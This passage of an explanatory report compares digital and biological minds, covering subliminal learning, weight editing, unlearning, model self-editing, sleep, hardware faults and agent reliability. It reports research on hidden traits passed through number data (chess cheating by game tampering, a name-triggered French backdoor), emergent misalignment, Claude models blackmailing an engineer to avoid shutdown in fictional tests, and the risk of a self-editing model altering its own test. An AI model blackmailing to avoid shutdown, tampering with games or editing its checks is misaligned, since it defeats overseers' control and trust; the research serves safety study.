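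Cloud and colleagues attribute this transfer to the starting weights that teacher and student share. The same weights affect both the numbers a model generates and the animals it prefers. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. In their experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

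Later experiments mostly agree, with some exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on the sequences named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

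Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which kind of similarity matters. They used versions of Pythia, a small model with 160 million weights, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the trait, then counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

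| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing starting weights between teacher and student clearly helped in Pythia models, but it wasn't necessary. In OLMo models, it gave no clear benefit unless teacher and student were the same model. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, even same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

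Part of the signal can be simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared as often as the teacher's did, which preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. They also found subliminal learning when they trained all of a student's weights, so it can't depend entirely on LoRA, the add-on method that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* names as the cause in its title.

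Skills can pass this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27 to 44 percent, and to 60 percent when they trained only one type of layer in both models. The teacher scored above 95 percent. Training the student directly on letter-counting examples works much better than this method.

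This kind of transfer is more worrying when it spreads bad habits. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher model cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, then write number sequences. Students trained only on these numbers tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. The researchers also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's. Filtering every mention of chess or French out of the training data would not have stopped either habit from spreading.

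### Why watching isn't always enough

Copies could also learn from records of what other copies did. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) shows why this can fail. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

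A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in the records the chosen box always held the prize. It will be wrong half the time. More records don't help, because none of them contain the missing fact.

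The mistake is for the model to treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, when only the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show how this error can build up, using an example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, and the expert plays the best one 60 percent of the time. A model that treated its own plays as the expert's tended to repeat them, because it counted each play as further evidence that it had found the best machine. In two of three sample runs of 20 plays, it settled on a bad one. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

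One remedy is to have an expert watch the learner and say, at each step, what the expert would have done. Another is to let the learner see everything the expert's choice depended on. If the situation makes clear what the task is, the problem may be negligible.

Digital minds may be able to share what they learn more completely than people can. A surgeon can't list everything that went into a decision, but an operator can save an agent's whole context window along with its actions. Another copy that trains on this record is missing much less of the information behind those actions, unless the record leaves something out, such as a confidential document that the first copy had read.

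### What companies pool now

The weights of today's commercial language models normally stay fixed after release, so even if a thousand instances work out the same solution one day, none will have it the next unless it was saved. Agents can share notes, instructions and code immediately, but lessons usually reach the weights only when the company trains a new version, partly on records of how people used the old one.

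Federated learning, which Google has used for its keyboard's word suggestions, comes closer to what Bostrom describes. Each phone trains a small model on what its owner types and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes from many phones and sends out an improved model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, discusses a more ambitious version suggested by the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialized agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" that would distill it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would learn a great deal, but the next thousand would mostly learn the same things. If a problem comes up in one job in a thousand, a thousand jobs give a 63 percent chance of meeting it and three thousand give 95 percent,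 after which more jobs help mostly with rarer problems.

Many lessons are also useful in only one place. Patel mentions a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. The answer depends partly on how that laboratory prepares its slides, so what an agent learned there would be of little use in other laboratories.

Privacy also limits pooling. If one instance works for a hospital and another for a law firm, neither client will want its secrets in weights that everyone uses, because models can memorize passages and repeat them. Sharing only gradients can still leak private data. In the delivery example, the first copy's gradient was −4 for distance and exactly 0 for stops, which reveals that its customer's delivery had no stops. Averaging gradients over thousands of users hides each user's data better, but it also weakens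 any lesson found in only a few users' data.

Pooling also spreads mistakes. If a dishonest customer persuades one agent that refunds need no receipt, and the agent writes this in a shared file, all the others may believe it within minutes. Averaging gradients dilutes an error made by one copy, but not an error made by many. An operator can test each update and return to an earlier version if necessary, but a test can miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. The subliminal-learning experiments show that inspecting the data may not reveal it either. These checks also take time, which makes it hard to synchronize every hour.

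It is established that copies of a network can pool what they learn during training, and that digital minds can pass on notes and programs almost instantly. Whether merging the weights of separately trained copies is an advantage depends on how far the copies have drifted apart. It is speculative that huge numbers of working copies could safely share all their lasting lessons every hour, or that emulations could exchange memories at all. The claim that every copy knows whatever one copy learns is overstated for today's language models.

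## Editing a digital mind in principle and in practice

Editing a digital mind means picking one thing to change and trying to leave the rest alone. This is more deliberate than pooling lessons, which changes every copy of a mind at once without anyone deciding what each weight should become. Bostrom lists this "editability" as a software advantage. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he imagines adding neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or making the neurons there more excitable, to see what happens. Sotala expects digital minds to edit themselves.

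Anyone who has a trained network's files can read every weight, change any weight and restore an earlier version. Editing also requires knowing which change will give the result you want. That is much harder, and without that knowledge the other three abilities are of limited use.

### Editing brains and editing networks

Doctors can already alter brains, though not precisely:

| | Drugs | Brain stimulation | Gene editing | Editing weights |
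|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Every cell that responds to the drug | Tissue near the electrode or coil | DNA in the cells it reaches | Any chosen weight |
| How to undo it | Stop the drug, though some effects last | Switch it off, though any surgery remains | Usually impossible | Load the saved file |

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement. Dopamine also affects motivation, so the drugs can change what people want. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 percent of those taking such drugs and 7 percent of the others.

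Gene editing can change how neurons work, but it can't write a particular memory. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits (3 billion letters at 2 bits each). That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the neocortex's synapses might hold, so genes can't specify each synapse.

The closest thing to editing a memory comes from experiments on mice. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues marked the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They later used light to reactivate those neurons while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. Afterwards the mouse froze in the harmless box, as if it remembered being shocked there. The researchers identified the right cells by their activity, without knowing what any synapse stored.

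Every weight in an artificial neural network has a known place in a file, and a one-line program can change it. Loading a copy saved before the edit restores the old mind exactly, though it doesn't undo anything the edited mind did in the meantime.

Trial and error is too slow to find which weights to change. At one second per test, testing one change to each of Kimi K3's three trillion weights would take 95,000 years. The gradient is far more efficient because it is calculated for every weight at once. Training can therefore find which weights to change to get a given result, but only if someone can score that result, and the gradient doesn't show what else the changes will affect.

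Some researchers have tried to work out what the weights mean, but nobody has fully succeeded yet. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into meaningful parts, but now puts more effort into research that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey's reasons include the urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

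### Changing one fact

Suppose a language model has learned that a company called Alder has its head office in Paris, and Alder then moves to Oslo. An engineer can update the model by editing one matrix, a table of weights. The matrix takes in the company's key, a list of numbers that represents the company, and outputs a score for each city.

In a tiny version, each key has two numbers and the matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Alder's key is (1, 0), so the output is 1 for Paris and 0 for Oslo. The engineer wants 0 and 1 instead. The smallest change that achieves this is

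new matrix = old matrix + (wanted output − current output) × key<sup>T</sup> ÷ (length of key)<sup>2</sup>

where key<sup>T</sup> is the key written as a row. The difference between the outputs is (−1, 1) and the key has length 1, so the engineer adds a matrix with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). This is a rank-one update, because a single column multiplied by a single row gives the whole added matrix. The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

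The same matrix also stores the head offices of two other companies, Birch and Cedar:

| Company | Key | Before | After the simple edit | After an edit that protects Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Oslo | (0, 1), Oslo |
| Birch | (0, 1) | (0, 1), Oslo | (0, 1), Oslo | (1.33, −0.33), Paris |
| Cedar | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), Paris | (0, 1.4), Oslo | (0.8, 0.6), Paris |

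The simple edit also moves Cedar to Oslo, because Cedar's key overlaps with Alder's. The engineer can prevent this by multiplying the column by the row (1, −1.33) instead of (1, 0), since that row gives zero for Cedar's key. But this edit moves Birch to Paris. With only two numbers per key, no edit can change Alder and protect both Birch and Cedar. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room, but a real model also has far more facts to protect.

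Kevin Meng and colleagues made this kind of edit well known in 2022. They used gradients to find the output one layer would need to produce for the model to give the new answer, then wrote it into that layer with a rank-one update. To limit damage to other facts, they adjusted the update using statistics about the keys the layer usually receives.

Even a successful edit can leave the model inconsistent. It may place Alder's head office in Oslo when asked for the city but in France when asked for the country, because the second answer depends on other weights. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to update such implied facts. Models did better when the new fact was put in the prompt, where they could reason from it.

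In 2025, stricter tests by Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that earlier researchers had made editing look easier than it was, partly by giving the model the correct beginning of an answer and testing whether it could continue. When models had to write the whole answer themselves, success fell from about 96 percent to 38.5 percent. Editing methods also failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits. This may be because each edit can slightly disturb other facts, as in the small matrix, and the disturbances add up.

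A note in the context window is usually better than an edit for a fact like Alder's move, because the note is easier to check and delete.

### Removing knowledge

A developer may also want a model to forget something, such as how to attack computer networks. Unlearning methods train the model to do badly on questions about the subject while keeping its other abilities. But a low score can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it and no longer uses it.

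Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Methods that worked on a wide range of questions appeared to rely on something like a backdoor, a hidden switch that certain inputs trigger. Here, text about hacking would trigger the switch and block the answer, while the facts stayed in the weights.

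Facts supposedly removed from a model can be recovered. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of these facts, and the models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on others that were not in the retraining data.

It may be safer never to teach the model the dangerous material. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 300 million tokens of further training. But they could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt, and a developer has to decide what to filter before the expensive part of training begins. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a compromise that confines dangerous knowledge to particular modules during pretraining, so that an operator can later switch those modules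 on or off.

### Changing a character

It is much harder to tell whether an edit to a model's character has worked than to check an edit to its factual knowledge. Facts have right answers that can be tested, but character affects what the model does in situations nobody has thought of.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small change in training could have surprisingly broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, and some of these answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the code was the same but the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer-security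 class. The apparent motive for writing the code seems to have affected what the model learned about its character.

Such changes are easier to investigate in a digital mind than in a brain, because researchers can compare the model neuron by neuron before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap did this with models trained to show emergent misalignment and other hidden behaviours, and found that the changed neurons could help an auditor discover what was wrong.

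Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had the opposite aim of making a model behave better. In fictional tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it did such things, averaged over the three tests:

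| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons well about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training an AI on examples of good behaviour did little unless the examples also included good reasons. Training it on conversations in which it advises a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training it on 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the tests, even though the AI doesn't face the dilemma itself. The advice conversations also improved behaviour more widely. Training directly on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in a separate, broader audit, so a developer who looked only at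 the tests would have thought the problem was solved.

The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude wrote a first answer to each user and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 percent, almost as high as with no training.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what they believed and what Claude believed, so they had not fully adopted the character. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in new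 settings.

Lindsey is less encouraging about this kind of training and writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Emergent misalignment is the reverse problem, in which a narrow change spreads too far. In both cases, developers can't reliably control how far a change spreads.

The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Claude worked without human help on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. For all ten, it found a fix that improved scores on the target benchmarks without reducing the models' abilities. So an automated researcher can often find a change that achieves a measurable result, even if nobody could have predicted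 which one would work. Such fixes may not improve behaviour outside the benchmarks, as the training on similar dilemmas shows.

### A model that edited itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find and fix a fault in its own weights without any training. They used four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

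Each model received its own graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could write programs to read and replace its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, to see the numbers passing between its layers or to compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked gradients. It also kept edits out of the model doing the work, so a bad edit couldn't affect that model's judgment during the session.

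The fault was that many answers ran out of tokens. In one session, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off about 80 percent of the largest model's answers, but 96 percent of those it finished were right. Sometimes the model had already found the answer but failed to stop. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times.

In that session, the model compared its internal numbers on finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference from its late layers. Its tests showed that these edits made it worse. It then tried layer 8, where it averaged the numbers over 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction *u*, scaled to length 1, and it weakened that direction by 5 percent in two matrices:

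new *W* = *W* − 0.05 × *u* *u*<sup>T</sup> *W*

If a matrix's output is (3, 4) and *u* is (0, 1), the new output is (3, 3.8). Like the edit about Alder's head office, this is a rank-one update. This edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

The researchers then added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it on 256 problems that the model couldn't read, and the model decided whether to go ahead. They report all of the first eight sessions under these rules:

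| Session | Edit | Decision | Change on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | +0.5 points (could be chance) |
| 2 | Subtracted a measured direction in layer 63 | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3 | None kept | Withdrew | None |
| 4 | None kept | Withdrew | None |
| 5 | Changed how fast information fades in one layer | Withdrew | Not tested |
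| 6 | Changed how fast information fades in 9 layers | Withdrew | Not tested |
| 7 | None kept | Withdrew | None |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 points |

The best edit, in session 8, changed a setting in every layer that keeps a running summary of the text. According to the model, this made old information fade faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that hit the token limit, now 16,384, fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. This 7.5-point drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly got better at finishing its answers rather than learning more mathematics.

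Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so the later edits didn't build on the earlier ones. Three independent results would be in rising order one time in six by chance. The experiment shows that a model can improve itself once, but it doesn't yet show that a model can keep doing so.

The smaller models failed in different ways. Nine-tenths of the 2-billion-weight model's programs didn't work, and it called itself "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and made other guesses. In all 17 of its comparisons, it solved no problems with the edits and 40 to 50 percent without them, yet it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.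 Each of these sizes had only one complete session on its own weights, so the size at which self-editing starts to work is uncertain.

In another test, the models had to repair a copy of themselves after the researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The damaged copy of the largest model solved no problems. The undamaged model found that the largest weight in one matrix was 1,397 times the typical weight there, while the ratio was at most about 162 in the other matrices it checked. It then capped the extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33 percent of unseen problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the original.

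Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised the figure to 55 percent, so most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from capping undamaged parts as well. Loading a clean copy would have fully restored the model. Repair is useful mainly when no good backup exists, or when the fault was there from the start, as with the unfinished answers.

### Testing thousands of altered copies

Sotala suggests a way to edit a mind without understanding it. A digital mind could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them over a long period, and delete those that were no better than the original.

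Testing many edits is feasible for mathematics problems. Testing one edit on 490 problems with eight answers each takes 3,920 answers, so testing a thousand edits takes 3.92 million. At 8,000 tokens per answer, the hypothetical training cluster that could generate 6.9 million tokens a second would finish in about an hour and a quarter.

But with that many tests, some useless edits will look good by luck. The check on 256 problems had a standard error of about 1.2 points. If a thousand edits had no effect, the best of them would still appear to raise accuracy by nearly 4 points. The remedy is to retest the most promising edits on new problems and to set aside some problems that play no part in choosing edits.

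Many qualities also take much longer to test than mathematical ability. An edit might make a financial adviser slightly too trusting, and it could be years before a clever fraud exposed the problem. Sotala recognizes that some changes could cause long-term problems that nobody notices at first, and recommends extended testing. This is sensible, but it sacrifices much of the speed that makes the proposal attractive.

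Editing emulations also raises an ethical problem. If an emulated person can suffer, testing thousands of altered copies and deleting the failures would be an experiment on thousands of people.

### Adding new mental modules

People see effortlessly because large parts of their brains specialize in vision. Bostrom argues that a mind with similar support for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a big advantage over people, who have to think about such subjects with general-purpose abilities. Sotala explains that a specialized module can exploit regularities in one kind of problem that a general method has to ignore.

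One proposed module, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called a "codic cortex", would let a digital mind perceive computer code as directly as people perceive objects. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light, although the light reaching their eyes is different. A mind with a codic cortex would similarly recognize that two programs written differently do the same thing. Language models are already good at programming without a separate module, so a general network may develop much of this specialization through training.

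Engineers have added new senses to trained networks. For example, they can give a language model sight by attaching a second network that turns images into lists of numbers, then training the two to work together. Without that training, the language model can't use the numbers. An emulated brain would also need training to use an added module, and its builders would need to know where to connect it.

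Replacing a part is easiest in software that people designed. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A programmer can swap in a faster algorithm and check that it gives the same answers. Nobody can replace a language model's judgment this way, because it isn't a separate part and there is no specification for a replacement to meet.

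A module for business strategy would also be hard to train. A network can learn the regularities in images from millions of examples, but a company may make only a few major decisions a year and never find out what the alternatives would have achieved. Sotala suggests that improving a module that designs other modules would have an especially large effect. This may be true, but no one has built such a module for general thinking.

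### When a mind can change its own goals

A self-editing mind could also change what it wants. The simplest danger is wireheading, in which a mind edits itself to believe that it is achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala's example is an emulated person who can't bear the thought of friends dying and creates a delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards the person may see no reason to remove the delusion, so a backup helps only if someone else can restore it.

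There is a good argument that a capable mind would try to avoid this. A mind that wants to protect its friends can foresee that a deluded version of itself would stop protecting them, so it has a reason to reject the edit. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued on similar grounds that most goal-seeking systems would try to preserve their goals. But to succeed, the mind also has to predict what each edit will do, and nobody has demonstrated that ability. Emergent misalignment came from training on examples of insecure code, which few people would have expected to affect a model's attitude to humanity.

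Sotala suggests that the mind could prove mathematically that an edit leaves its goals unchanged, or it could test altered copies of itself. A proof requires an exact definition of the goals, which a designed machine might have but a language model or an emulated person would not. Testing requires no such definition, but it can miss harmful changes. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of causing a harmful change that went undetected, a mind that made 100 edits would have a 63 percent chance of at least one.

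The test must also be out of the mind's reach, or the easiest way to improve the score is to edit the test. Fan and colleagues didn't block file access in their earlier sessions, so they checked all 573 programs the models had run and found that none had opened the test problems. For the eight later sessions, they sealed off the model's workspace and kept the final check outside it. They also recommend that a person approve every self-edited model before anyone uses it. It also helps to have the original model decide whether to accept an edit, because the edit then can't change the goals used to judge it. This protection weakens if each edited model judges the next.

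Anyone with a trained network's files can read every weight, change any of them and restore a saved version. The same would be true of a brain emulation. Knowing which change will produce a wanted result requires a good test for that result, and doesn't make it possible to predict the change's side effects. Self-editing has corrected one kind of fault in one model, but repeated self-improvement by this method is speculative, as is adding new modules for subjects such as business strategy. The claim that digital minds are easy to redesign because their weights are easy to change is overstated.

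## Working without sleep, fatigue or ageing

In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. A digital mind could have three separate advantages: it might not need sleep, it might not get worse at a task the longer it works, and it might not age.

A digital mind that never stops can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person with a 40-hour working week. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so giving up sleep would add only 50 percent to their waking time. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from the time people spend on meals, family and everything else besides work. Employers can also cover all 168 hours by hiring people in shifts, so working nonstop helps most when a job is hard to share or hand over.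 A 400-hour job of that kind takes one person ten weeks, but a mind that never stops needs less than two and a half.

### Why brains sleep

A sleeping animal can't eat or watch for predators, so sleep probably does something important. One likely function is memory consolidation, the process that makes new memories last. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues gave rats electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of brain activity that accompany this replay. These rats learned a maze more slowly than others that received the same pulses slightly later, after each burst. But replay also happens in awake, resting rats, so consolidation may require a break from new experience more than sleep itself.

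The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, proposed by Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, holds that a day's learning strengthens more synapses than it weakens. According to the hypothesis, sleep then weakens most of them again, because otherwise they would use too much energy and run out of room to grow. In 2017 their group measured nearly 7,000 synapses in mice and found that the contact areas were about 18 percent smaller after sleep than after waking, although the largest synapses kept their size. But sleep may build some synapses while it weakens others. In 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues found that mice that slept after learning to balance on a spinning rod grew more new connections than mice kept awake.

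The most disputed idea is that sleep washes waste out of the brain. *Sleep as the Foundation of Brain Health* describes how fluid flows through channels around the blood vessels and carries waste away. In animals, the space between brain cells was 60 percent larger during sleep, which would let more fluid through. *Glymphatic Dysfunction Across Neurological Disorders* reports faster clearance in sleeping and anaesthetized mice than in awake ones. According to *Glymphatic system*, one night without sleep raises levels of amyloid-beta, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, in parts of the brain. But active neurons release more of this protein, so slower clearance may not be the whole explanation.

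Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*. *Rethinking the Conditions and Mechanism for Glymphatic Clearance* accepts that clearance is greatest during rest and sleep at night but disputes the proposed mechanism, partly because much of the evidence comes from a small area of cortex in anaesthetized mice.

A trained network with fixed weights has no waste to clear and no synapses to rebalance. A brain emulation might still need sleep. Its builders could leave out the waste, but if sleep also consolidates memories and rebalances synapses, they would have to simulate sleep or replace it with something that does the same job. An emulation running at ten times human speed would finish eight hours of sleep in 48 minutes, but would still spend a third of its time asleep.

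### Why people tire

People get worse at some tasks long before they need to sleep. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report whenever it jumped twice as far as usual, a task modelled on watching radar. Within half an hour, their detection rate had fallen by 10 to 15 percent.

In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people spent six hours or less in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, they did as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, but most didn't realize how impaired they were.

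Hard thinking may also cause fatigue by changing the brain's chemistry. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had 40 people do either hard or easy versions of the same mental tasks for more than six hours. The group with the hard tasks ended up with more glutamate, a chemical neurons use to signal each other, in a part of the brain involved in self-control. They also became more likely to choose smaller rewards that came sooner or took less effort. The researchers suggest that glutamate builds up during hard thinking and makes further effort harder, but their scans couldn't show whether the buildup caused the fatigue.

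A rival theory is that fatigue signals that time would be better spent on something else. This would explain why a more interesting task can revive a tired person. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the popular idea that self-control runs down with use and found almost no effect, which is a good reason to be cautious about any theory in which effort uses something up.

### What breaks in a data centre

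Processors don't get tired, but they do fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, and roughly 78 percent of the stops were due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the stops, and only three required significant manual work. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

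Failures were frequent mainly because the run used so many chips. At the same rate per chip, a model running on eight chips would stop about once every nine months. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a higher failure rate per chip from Meta, with one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips, which is equivalent to one every six weeks on eight chips.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from Meta:

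| Chips | Average time between failures | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours, at eight chips per server | 95–97% |
| About 100,000, old method | 18 minutes | 44% |
| About 100,000, new method | 18 minutes | 80% |

With the old method, every chip had to stop when one failed, and restarting took ten minutes out of every 18. The new method divides the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. If a chip fails, the other groups keep training while its group restarts and copies the current weights from them. This cuts the delay from ten minutes to three.

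Faults that nobody notices are the hardest to deal with. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as incorrect results that the hardware gives no warning of. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. In Meta's run on 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent or other numerical errors to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The team now runs identical calculations on many servers and compares the results to find faulty ones.

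A training run can resume after a failure because engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a file with the weights and everything else the run needs to continue. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a simple setup with 60 machines and four spares. Hardware problems came up almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

Frequent checkpoints mean that a failure destroys less work, but saving them takes time. If saving takes *C* minutes and failures are *M* minutes apart on average, a rule that John Young published in 1974 gives the best interval:

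minutes between checkpoints ≈ √(2 × *C* × *M*)

If saving a checkpoint takes half a minute and failures are three hours apart, the best interval between checkpoints is about 13 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then take up about 7 percent of the time. That share rises to about 24 percent if failures are 18 minutes apart, not counting restart time.

A model that has finished training is much easier to recover because its weights no longer change. If a chip fails, another machine that already holds the weights can load the text of the session and continue.

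### Do agents get worse during a long job?

Even if the hardware never fails, an AI agent may do worse as a job goes on. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares their success on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time.

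Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents have a constant risk of failing for each minute of a task. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped this idea after Gus Hamilton analysed METR's data with a more flexible formula:

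chance of success = 0.5<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* = (task length ÷ 50 percent horizon)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *k* is 1, the risk is constant. If *k* is above 1, the risk rises during the task, as it would with fatigue, and if *k* is below 1, it falls. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced because *k* was statistically significantly below 1 for every AI model.

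| Task length | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't show whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls within a task, because some tasks are harder than others. Agents may therefore not become more reliable as they work, even though these numbers suggest that they do. If an agent has a 1 percent risk of failing per hour on half of all tasks and 50 percent on the rest, it will complete 74.5 percent of one-hour tasks, 61.5 percent of two-hour tasks and 54.8 percent of three-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 25.5 percent in the first hour to 17 percent in the second and 11 percent in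 the third, though it never changed for any task. Real tasks differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

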